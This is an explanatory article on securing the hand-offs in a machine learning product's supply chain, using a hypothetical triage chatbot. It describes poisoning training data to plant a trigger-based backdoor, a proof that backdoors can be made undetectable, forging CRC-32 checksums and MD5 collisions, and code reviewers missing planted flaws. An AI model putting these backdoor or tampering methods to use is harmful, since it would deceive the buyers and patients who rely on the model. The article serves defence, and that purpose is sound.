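# Questionnaires, code reviews, checksums and hashes as security controls between the phases of a machine learning product's life cycle

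## The phases of a machine learning product and the boundaries between them

A machine learning product is software whose behaviour comes more from a trained model than from rules a programmer wrote. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the weights depend on data, code and older models that often come from other organisations. Anyone who can secretly change one of these inputs can change the product, so companies check work when it passes from one team, company or machine to the next. Four common checks are supplier questionnaires, code reviews, checksums and hashes.

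A phase boundary is a point where work changes hands in this way. An artifact is anything that crosses the boundary, whether a dataset, code, a software package, a file of weights or a configuration file. A compromise is a deliberate, unauthorised or hidden change to an artifact or the process that makes it. A control is a check or rule applied at a boundary to stop or reveal a compromise.

### From raw data to a running service

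There is no agreed list of phases. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies (NSA, 2025) uses six stages from the US standards institute NIST, running from planning and design to operation and monitoring. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) divides the life cycle more finely, with separate stages for acquiring, trading, curating and storing data. A control needs something to inspect, so the most practical way to divide the life cycle is by its artifacts.

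| Phase | What happens | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A company gathers, scrapes or buys text, images or records | Raw dataset |
| Preparation and labelling | People and scripts remove duplicates, fix errors and attach the right answers | Labelled training dataset |
| Writing training code | Engineers define the model's structure and the way training will run | Code, configuration files and a list of required software packages |
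| Training | Machines adjust the weights, often starting from an existing model | Weights, and intermediate copies called checkpoints |
| Conversion and packaging | Tools change the file format or numerical precision and bundle the weights with settings | Release package |
| Distribution | A repository or file server passes the package on | Copies of the package |
| Deployment | Servers load a copy and answer users | The running service |

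Few organisations do all of this themselves. According to ODNI, the office of the US director of national intelligence, training a model or assembling a dataset is expensive, so many organisations outsource some or all of the work, or fine-tune a model from an open repository. Herpig cites a 2016 survey in which data scientists spent 80% of their time preparing data, a task most of them disliked, and concludes that this phase is also a good candidate for outsourcing.

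Boundaries also exist within a single company. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose sponsors include Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to its host, OASIS Open. The paper describes a typical large language model as passing through initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, with a different team at each stage and separate storage in between. If the permissions on that storage are set wrongly, an insider can alter the weights, and many downstream applications will inherit the change.

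Configuration files are easy to overlook in this list. The coalition gives the example of a training run configured to draw 80% of its text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who raised the forum share to 25% would change the model without altering any documents, and every check on the data files would still pass. The coalition therefore wants a cryptographic record of these proportions as well as of the data.

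### A triage chatbot with five boundaries

Take an imaginary company that sells a chatbot for medical triage. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Artifacts cross five boundaries on the way to those patients:

- B1: the company buys data. A broker delivers a large set of patient messages, each with a nurse's verdict on how urgent it was.
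- B2: engineers download a base model and several software packages from public repositories. The base model already handles ordinary language, and the company will fine-tune it on the bought messages.
- B3: a new version of the company's own training code enters the training run.
- B4: the company sends the trained weights to a contractor for quantization, which converts them to lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The contractor returns a smaller file.
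- B5: the company copies the finished release to its production servers.

Whether a received file should match an earlier one depends on the boundary. Bought data, a downloaded model and a copied release should match what the sender sent, bit for bit. Training code at B3 is new each time, so it has no earlier file to match. At B4 the returned file must differ from the one sent out, because the company is paying to have the weights changed. Controls that compare two files therefore work well for the first group but are much less useful at B3 and B4.

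### How a compromise travels

Training makes a very large number of small corrections to a model's weights. For each example, the model produces an answer, and the training program adjusts the weights in the direction that would have brought the answer closer to the label. After enough adjustments, the weights reflect the examples, including any false ones.

Poisoning exploits this by altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose someone at the broker adds invented messages to the set that crosses B1. Each describes chest pain, mentions the same brand of thermometer and is labelled "stay at home". The corrections from these messages train the model to treat the brand name as a sign that nothing is wrong. Chest pain without the brand name still gets the right answer, because many correctly labelled examples adjust the weights towards it.

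The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An ordinary accuracy test will miss it unless a tester happens to type the brand name. Herpig imagines a traffic-sign classifier for self-driving cars that works as intended until it is shown a 42 speed limit sign, which normally does not exist. The classifier reads it as a stop sign, and every car in the area that uses the classifier brakes hard. Other compromises have no trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) distinguishes backdoors from tampering that makes a model worse in general and from tampering that biases the model or degrades it on particular categories of input.

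A little notation shows why the damage spreads. Write training as a procedure *T* that takes a dataset *D*, code *C* and base weights *w*₀ and produces new weights:

*w* = *T*(*D*, *C*, *w*₀)

A change to any of the three inputs can change *w*. The contractor then computes *q* = *Q*(*w*), where *Q* is quantization, and each server runs a copy of *q*. Neither step uses the dataset *D*, so the people who handle *q* may never see it, but any problems in it can still reach their users.

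The base weights *w*₀ come from somebody else's training run, with its own data and code, so the chain can be several companies long. The NSA says that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any further models built on them. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably fix this, because research that Herpig cited found that backdoors in a pre-trained model can persist after retraining. If the triage company later builds a version for children from the same weights and licenses another to an insurer, both products start with the thermometer problem.

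Where an attacker enters also affects who is harmed. Herpig argues that attacks on public datasets and pre-trained models are usually untargeted, since they affect every later user. Once a company has curated data for its own purpose, an attacker with access to that data can target that company alone. In the triage example, a poisoned base model at B2 would probably reach many firms, and one of them might notice and warn the rest. If an insider altered the weights at B4, nobody outside the triage company would encounter them.

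A compromise can also change form as it moves between phases. The coalition describes a compromised Python package that silently modifies training data. The package crosses B2 as bad code and produces bad data during the run. Afterwards, the effect remains only in the weights. An engineer could delete the package the next day and scan the release for malicious code without finding any.

It is best to catch a compromise at the first boundary it crosses, because a trained model is usually harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix ordinary software by changing some lines and shipping an update. To remove a manipulation from a trained model, Herpig writes, developers have to redo the model with new or changed data, which may mean repeating several phases. The old version stays in service, still vulnerable, until they finish.

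### What each control asks

A questionnaire is a set of written questions that a supplier answers about its practices. *Evaluating your supply chain security*, from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, includes a question about whether the organisation validates the signatures and checksums of all the outside packages it uses before building with them. The answer describes how the supplier works, but it is not a finding about any particular file the supplier delivers.

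In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change to determine what it does before the team accepts it. At B3, the reviewer could notice a line that skips the filtering of suspicious records. The reviewer normally doesn't read the bought records, because they are not code.

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file to reveal accidental corruption. The sender and receiver each compute it, and a mismatch shows that the file changed in transit or on a disk. A checksum does not protect against deliberate tampering, because an attacker can adjust the altered file until it produces the same number.

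A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint of a file, designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The receiver checks whether it has the original file by comparing the file's hash with a reference hash, a trusted value from the publisher or the company's own records. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved that hash.

People often use "checksum" and "hash" interchangeably. Many download pages label a cryptographic hash a "checksum", and the NSA recommends checksums and hashes in the same sentence as ways to verify that nobody has tampered with data. A buyer who reads that a supplier "uses checksums" should ask whether they are cryptographic hashes.

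The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they do not detect changes made before publication. If the broker's dataset was already poisoned when the broker computed the hash, the file will still match at B1. After training, the company will hash the affected weights and store the result as the reference for B5. The check will then pass on every server even though the model is backdoored.

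### Who recommends these controls

Herpig made the case early, in an analysis for a Berlin think tank. Herpig calls for digital signatures on datasets, software libraries and pre-trained models, and suggests a bill of materials listing the product's components. Suppliers would have to meet a catalogue of security criteria, with outside auditors confirming compliance at least once a year, which is stricter than having suppliers fill in a form about themselves. Herpig also thought it unlikely that an attacker would replace a stored model with a near-identical backdoored copy, partly because a hash check would reveal the swap. This reasoning holds at B5 but not at B4, where the company expects a different file back and has no known hash to compare it with.

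Government agencies and industry groups have since published more detailed guidance. For bought or downloaded data, the NSA recommends that whoever compiles a dataset attach a hash to each raw item, and that whoever downloads it check the hashes and discard any item that fails. It also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could sign it in good faith without realizing that its data or model had been poisoned.

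The Australian guidance, first published in October 2025 with partner agencies from seven other countries, focuses more on dealings with the vendor. It lists questions for buyers to ask, such as "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" It recommends writing security requirements, including audit rights, into contracts, and quarantining and testing outside data before it enters an organisation's systems. All of this is relevant to B1. The guidance also recommends a registry of the specific model versions that a company has verified, tested and approved, which would supply the reference hashes for B5.

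The Coalition for Secure AI's June 2025 paper is most detailed on the middle of the chain. At B2, the coalition wants engineers to pin each software package to an exact version with a verified hash. At B3, it asks for review by two people and warns that systems that let developers bring unreviewed local changes into a production training run are a serious insider risk. It recommends signing weights and verifying the signatures after training, before deployment and while the model is running. It also identifies format conversion as a separate point of attack, which is close to the situation at B4. A signature on the returned file would show that the contractor approved it, but not that quantization was the only change the contractor made. In November 2025, the coalition followed up with a separate framework on signing, announced in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable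 Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems, an ingredient list like Herpig's. They include a hash of the model file, a hash of each dataset, the dataset's origin and processing steps, and the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. If a base model later turned out to be bad, the triage company could use the lineage entry to check whether its product was built on that model. The list is voluntary, and whoever compiles it may enter the model's hash as unknown if they don't have access to the file. The working group says that such a list is not sufficient on its own and has to feed into other security tools. In a 2026 update, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies added component hashes to the equivalent list for ordinary software.

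These documents agree closely, but they were not produced independently. The NSA and the Australian, British and New Zealand cyber security centres are named on both the data guidance of May 2025 and the supply chain guidance of October 2025, and the British centre also worked on the G7 list. The G7 list describes itself as a product of expert consensus, which does not measure how many compromises a control catches. The market for AI model security tools is growing, but the Australian guidance warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and tells users to assess the tools for themselves.

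## What mathematics guarantees about checksums, hashes and signatures

The strength of a checksum, hash or signature is easier to establish than that of most controls because much of it follows from arithmetic. But these controls only show whether the file that arrived is the one the sender meant to send, and that depends on assumptions about how much an attacker can compute and which machines the attacker controls.

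### Checksums and accidents

A cyclic redundancy check treats a file as a long binary number and divides it by a fixed number, using arithmetic in which nothing carries from one column to the next. The remainder is the checksum. CRC-32, the version used in ZIP files and Ethernet, produces a 32-bit remainder.

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible remainders, so random corruption leaves the checksum unchanged about once in 4.3 billion cases. CRC-32 does even better on the short bursts of errors that hardware tends to produce, because it catches every change that fits within a run of 32 bits. This is ample protection against a failing disk for a release that the triage company copies to its own servers at B5.

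An attacker can choose which bits of a file to change. In a file of fixed length, flipping a particular bit always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the rest of the file contains. Suppose an intruder alters the triage model's weights on the file server. To restore the old checksum, the intruder works out which of its bits have changed, then solves 32 simple equations to find four bytes that change them back. These can replace any four neighbouring bytes of padding. The intruder could instead adjust the lowest-order bits of a few dozen weights, with practically no effect on the chatbot's answers. A laptop can do this in well under a second, so the detection rate against a competent attacker is close to zero.

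### What SHA-256 adds

SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. It mixes the input so thoroughly that nobody knows a way to steer the result. Two properties matter for checking files:

- Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. The attacker is free to choose both files.
- Second-preimage resistance means that, given one particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Here the attacker has to match a file that already exists.

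Files with equal hashes must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. The chance of meeting such a pair by accident is easy to bound. Among *n* files there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2²⁵⁶ if hashes behave like random numbers. The chance of at least one match is therefore at most about

*n*² / 2²⁵⁷

For *n* = 10¹⁰ files, the probability that at least two share a 256-bit hash is roughly *n*²/2²⁵⁷, or 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸. Among only 77,000 files, there is an even chance that at least two share a CRC-32 checksum.

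Deliberate search is also infeasible, as long as trial and error is the best method. Finding two files with the same hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A billion machines, each hashing a billion files a second, would need about ten trillion years. Finding another file with the same hash as a given file takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Nobody has proved that trial and error is the best way to attack SHA-256. Confidence in the hash comes from years of failed attacks on the full function. In 2024 cryptographers produced a practical collision for a version cut down to 31 of its 64 steps.

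Researchers have found shortcuts for producing collisions in two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 collisions were published in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now make them in seconds. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Neither function is safe to use where an attacker can prepare both files. A dishonest broker at B1 could build a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, send the clean one to an auditor, and deliver the poisoned one to the triage company. The company would compare its file with the auditor's hash and find a match.

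There is still no practical way to create a file with the same MD5 hash as a file that someone else made, so an old MD5 value from an honest publisher offers some protection. But the buyer would have to know that no attacker helped prepare the original file, and buyers rarely do. SHA-256 removes this problem with almost no extra work.

### Checking a downloaded model

At B2 the triage company downloads a base model, which is usually a folder of files. A sound check takes six steps:

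1. List every file in the folder, including the configuration, any code and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file and write it next to the file's path.
3. Sort the list and hash it. Changing, renaming, adding or removing any file changes this final hash.
4. Obtain the publisher's reference hash by a route that doesn't pass through the download server.
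5. Compare the two values in full.
6. Load exactly the bytes that passed.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls the list in the first three steps a manifest. An attacker can use any file that the manifest leaves out. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure, before they verify their copy, that nobody has added, removed or modified files in it. IBM's verification command skips the folder where the Git version-control system keeps its records. This is sensible because those records differ between copies, but it leaves everything in that folder unchecked.

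The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. Many download pages show the hash beside the file. An intruder who controls the page can replace both the model and its hash, so the check passes for everyone. A hash on the same server still catches a broken download or a tampered mirror elsewhere, but it doesn't protect against a compromise of the server itself.

Some companies use the hash they recorded at their first download as the reference. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a match with this hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since that download, but not whether they were the right bytes to begin with.

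The last step guards against changes to the model between check and use. A typical script opens the weights file, hashes it, closes it, and then asks another program to open the file by name. Anyone who can write to the disk can swap the file in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar risk when the main processor checks the model and then copies it to the GPU, the chip that runs it. An attacker with access to the GPU's memory or the connection can alter the weights after the check. The paper proposes hashing on the GPU itself, but its sample loading code hashes the file and then opens it a second time to load it, so the file on disk can still be swapped between the two steps. To prevent this, a loader can read the file into memory once, hash that copy, and load the model from it.

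### Signatures and public logs

With plain hashes, the triage company needs a trustworthy way to get every new reference hash. If the publisher signs its releases, the company needs a trustworthy way to get only the publisher's public key, and only once. The publisher signs the hash of the file list with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company can then accept later releases even from a repository it doesn't trust.

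Users still need a safe way to get the public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells them to download the model and its signature from the company's model catalogue, and to fetch the public certificate, which contains the key, from the catalogue's own web service. An intruder with full control of the catalogue and that service could replace all three. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier, or compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

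Theft of the private key is a separate danger. If a repository keeps one signing key on a server so that releases can go out automatically, whoever breaks into the server can sign anything. The Update Framework, a design for software repositories, divides signing among several keys. Offline keys are used to approve the list of files and hashes and to specify which other keys are trusted. The only key that has to be online signs just a short-lived statement that the list is up to date. Nesbitt explains that an intruder who steals this key can't add a package or change a hash. The intruder also can't pass off an old, vulnerable release as the latest, because version numbers may only go up.

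Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers sign files without keeping long-lived keys. A publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated build job. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The publisher signs the file and deletes the key. A timestamp or public log entry later shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

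Unlike a signature alone, the log provides a way to discover misuse. Each entry feeds into a running cryptographic summary, so the log's operator can't delete or rewrite an entry undetected once others have seen the summary. A publisher can watch the log for signatures in its name that it never made. If users accept only signatures that appear in the log, a thief has to leave public evidence of every forgery. Somebody has to be watching, though, and may discover the forgery only after people have installed the file.

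Logs also record less than people may assume. McCann (2026) notes in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that the public log for packages in the Go programming language stops anyone from silently replacing a published version, but it also lists packages that attackers publish. Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which repository delivered it. McCann proposes that the repository add a second signature.

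An unauthorized release can carry a valid signature. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares Debian, a Linux distribution, with the public repositories for languages such as Python and JavaScript. Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code uploaded by vetted people, then signs the result. A language repository accepts finished packages from anyone with an account. If it signs them, the signature shows only that the package matches what somebody uploaded, so the repository would also sign a release uploaded by a thief with a stolen access token.

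Software faults can also make these guarantees fail. On 3 December 2026, the security company Chainguard disclosed that Sigstore had accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature was valid for every message. An attacker with one stolen login token could obtain a ten-minute certificate for that key and keep signing new files indefinitely, because the signature never changed and its original timestamp therefore remained valid. Chainguard had reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes that day, but older versions of the verification software remain vulnerable.

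Attacks have made more progress against signature algorithms than against SHA-256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. According to the cryptographer JP Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the security of one version of HAWK fell from its target of 128 bits to at most 108. The AES attack covers seven of ten rounds and does not threaten the full cipher. Neither attack affected any production system, and neither concerns SHA-256.

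In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found further cryptographic weaknesses, according to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The companies have not named the algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. In March 2027, Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256. Sigstore can also use ECDSA, so model publishers may have to sign their releases again with newer algorithms. A company that keeps its own SHA-256 reference hashes on a well-protected machine can check the hashed files without a signature.

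### Who signs models

There was no common format for signing a whole model until the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published one in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list once. The list can include datasets, and the signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers may sign with company certificates, Sigstore, self-signed certificates or bare keys. A bare key shows that two releases came from the same holder, but the buyer has to find out separately who the holder is.

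OpenSSF wants publishers to sign a model during training, and others to verify the signature when the model reaches a repository, when a team selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. In the triage example, the company would check the publisher's signature at B2, sign its own weights after fine-tuning, and verify the release on each server at B5.

B4 is harder because the contractor returns a different file. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) defines three maturity levels for signing, the second of which links the signatures of related models. At that level, the quantized file would carry a record of the model it came from and who converted it, but the record wouldn't show whether the conversion was sound.

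Repeating a step could supply the missing evidence. Nesbitt describes in-toto, a system in which whoever performs each step of a production process signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Its rules can require two independent parties to perform the same step and get identical output. If the triage company had two contractors quantize the same weights with the same software and settings, matching hashes would be strong evidence that neither had inserted anything. This works only if the conversion produces identical bits every time, and Spoczynski and Melara warn that random processes and hardware-specific optimizations make that difficult in machine learning.

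Some large publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. One example on its page is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature attests to what NVIDIA released, not to what happened during Meta's training. IBM still labels its signatures experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model at upload under the uploader's account. This requires no extra work from authors, which should help adoption, but a thief who took over an account could also upload models and have them signed under that account.

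None of these announcements gives the number of users who verify what they download. Ordinary programming, where signing has existed for much longer, suggests that voluntary adoption can remain low. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded code changes and found signatures on 17.59% of them.

### What hashing costs

Publishers and users sometimes skip checks because models are large. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, timed hashing on six models. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights in 8.6 gigabytes, and hashing it on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function.

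Ordinary SHA-256 is slow on large files partly because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry uses a hash tree instead. It splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them all in parallel on a GPU. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes about 21 rounds. Changing any block changes the root. After a legitimate change to a single block, Sentry has to recompute only the 21 or so hashes above it.

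The best speedup over the main processor was 269-fold, for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. The gain for SHA-256 on the same graphics card was smaller, from 1.1-fold to 30-fold, because modern processors have built-in instructions for it. A data-centre GPU reached 52-fold. The fastest method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, and signing took about nine milliseconds.

The root of a hash tree differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the publisher and buyer have to agree on the method and block size. Sentry's model hash covers the weights in memory, so configuration and tokenizer files need their own check.

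For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the records. The total doesn't depend on the records' order, so a training program can shuffle the triage messages and still confirm at the end that it used the broker's whole set and nothing else. On one small text dataset, checking took 76% of the data-loading time on the main processor and 5% with Sentry. However, they shortened the total to 64 bytes, from 2,048 in the 2019 design they follow. A sum of hashes is much easier to forge than an ordinary hash of the same length, so a company facing a capable attacker should prefer the longer version.

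Today's largest models are far bigger than GPT2-XL. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that SHA-256 on a main processor can take several minutes for a typical 100-gigabyte model. At Gan and Ghodsi's slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, it would take five minutes. But Spoczynski and Melara also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes, or about a minute per 100 gigabytes. Differences in storage speed, processor and hash function could explain the gap. Even a five-minute delay matters little at B2, where the company checks a download once. It matters more at B5 if new servers have to start quickly whenever demand rises.

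### Checking only a sample

A company might try to save time by checking a few blocks at random. Suppose a file has *N* blocks and an attacker has altered *m* of them. A randomly chosen block is sound with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. If the company checks *k* blocks, the chance that all of them are sound, and that the attack goes unnoticed, is about

(1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of a file's 10,000 blocks. Checking one random block misses the alteration with probability 0.999. To reduce the chance that every check misses to 5%, the number of checks, *k*, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. This formula assumes that the same block can be picked more than once. Without repeats, about 2,600 checks are needed, which is still about a quarter of the file.

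The attacker chooses how many blocks to alter, and altering fewer makes detection by sampling less likely. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection when 100 blocks are altered, but when only one is altered, the same chance requires checking 95% of the file. A full hash catches that one block every time, so sampling makes little sense when a program can read the whole file.

Sampling is more useful when a person has to do the checking. At B1, the triage company could ask nurses to reread some of the purchased messages. If 100 messages in a million were poisoned, the nurses would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they recognised a poisoned message only half the time, they would have to read about 60,000 to have the same chance of spotting one. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find widespread careless labelling, but a poor way to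 find a small, deliberate attack.

### The same file can still be harmful

All these calculations concern whether a model is the same as the one its publisher hashed, so they can't expose a backdoor that was already there. To find one, the triage company would have to inspect the model itself, and there are mathematical limits on what inspection can achieve.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can add a hidden signature check to any classifier, so that the model gives the trainer's chosen answer whenever part of the input contains a valid signature. Without the private key, a buyer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and signing a model to protect its download relies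 on the same assumption.

A buyer who can read the weights might notice the extra machinery. The other result removes that hope for some simple models. Let *w* be weights from honest training and *w*′ weights from the malicious version. For every inspection procedure *A* that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

|Pr[*A*(*w*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*w*′) = 1]| is negligible,

where an output of 1 means that the inspector raises an alarm. The inspector may have all the weights and the training data. Raising an alarm on backdoored models then means raising it almost equally often on clean ones, so the false alarms cancel out any benefit.

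The construction works on classifiers built from random Fourier features. Such a model computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)) for an input *x* and many random vectors *g*, each with a random offset *b*, and learns a weight for each result. An honest trainer draws every *g* from a normal distribution. The malicious trainer picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g* so that *g*·*s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, which flips the model's decision. The malicious trainer does the rest of the training honestly, on clean data.

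Spotting the difference would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards rest on related problems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic published four AI-generated papers on such systems on 30 November 2026. One gives an improved quantum attack that is still far from practical, and the other three support the systems' security. A real break would weaken encryption, but it could also make these backdoors detectable.

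The theorem covers random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, certain networks with one hidden layer, but not the kind of language model behind the triage chatbot when the buyer can read the weights. It also assumes that the attacker controls the random choices in training, which someone who only slips false messages into a broker's dataset does not. The theorem rules out a general scanner that could certify any model as free of backdoors, but cruder backdoors may well be detectable.

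Other defences remain possible. The malicious trainer breaks the rules only when choosing random numbers, so a buyer could supply those numbers and repeat enough of the training to confirm that the trainer used them. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship, though medical triage is unlikely to be that simple.

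## Experiments on whether code reviewers find planted flaws

Hash checks don't help decide whether the new training code that crosses B3 is safe, so somebody has to read it. The chance that a reader will spot a flaw can't be derived from theory, so researchers have measured it by planting flaws in code and counting the reviewers who found them.

### How a change gets approved

Code review began in the 1970s as a formal inspection meeting. Most organisations now use a lighter process called modern code review, which, as Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Less is More*, needs no meeting and deals with one change at a time. At the triage company it would go like this:

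1. An engineer edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. A title and description explain the purpose of the change.
2. A review tool shows the diff, a view of the lines that the engineer added, removed or altered.
3. A server runs automated tests on the new version.
4. A second engineer reads the diff, asks for corrections if necessary, and approves it.
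5. The repository merges the change. A technical rule, often called branch protection, blocks any merge without passing tests and an approval from someone other than the author.

Without the rule in the last step, an engineer in a hurry could skip the review, and so could someone who stole an engineer's password. Even with the rule, if an approval stays valid after the author makes further edits, the merged code may differ from what the second engineer approved. Administrators can often override the rule. It also protects only the repository, so a training run that loads code from an engineer's laptop bypasses the review.

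### What the reviewer sees

Review works best on short pieces of text that people wrote by hand. Much of a machine learning product takes other forms.

| Artifact | What appears in the diff |
|---|---|
| Training script or data filter | The altered lines |
| Configuration file | The old and new settings |
| List of required packages | Package names and versions, but not the code inside the packages |
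| Generated file | Often thousands of lines, which many tools hide by default |
| Weights or dataset | Usually a notice that the file changed, or a new hash |

Teams usually store weights and datasets outside the code repository and keep a short pointer to each file in the repository. When a file changes, the reviewer sees one SHA-256 hash replaced by another and can't tell from the hashes what changed in the file.

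Code reviewers can still catch changes that hashes miss, such as an insider raising the share of forum posts in the training text. The diff would show the new number, but the reviewer would have to know that it was too high.

Third-party libraries are a known weak point in code review. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, and eight raised the problem of these libraries, whose code is often missing from the repository that developers review. At B3, a reviewer may see only that a library's version number went up.

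### Experiments with human reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist, so some may have found more because they were more willing to report suspected flaws.

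In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether it matters how familiar a flaw looks. Their 146 participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security at first. Each participant received one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check what the user typed:

- The code for 80 participants pasted the user's text straight into a database command. This allows SQL injection, an attack that appears in textbooks and even in jokes. Of these participants, 52 (65%) found the flaw.
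- The code for the other 66 let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money for them. Only 14 (21%) noticed.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the negative-number flaw, but 60 of the 146 participants never found their flaw. The negative-number flaw was not technically difficult, but it had no well-known pattern for reviewers to recognize. A bad line in a data filter would probably resemble this flaw more than SQL injection.

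The 2022 experiment tested whether instructions could help reviewers find flaws. Braz and colleagues gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change with two flaws. The code wrote users' email addresses and passwords to an error log when a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with the outdated MD5 hash. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
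|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking for a security review raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even with the short checklist, which contained only items relevant to the change.

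The request takes little effort to make, so the triage company could add it to every pull request for training code. It might work less well once reviewers have seen it many times, since participants in the experiment saw it only once. They were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code. Engineers reviewing their own project know more about it and have more at stake, but they also have deadlines and often face much longer changes.

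Reviewers seem to need a reminder to look for security problems. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 developers which issues they looked for in a review, only nine mentioned security. After the survey brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. A company that asks a supplier whether its reviewers consider security may get a similarly flattering answer.

### Records from real projects

Data from working projects avoids the artificial setting of experiments. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (Bosu et al., 2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650. These figures don't give a detection rate, because it is hard to tell from project data how many vulnerable changes reviewers missed.

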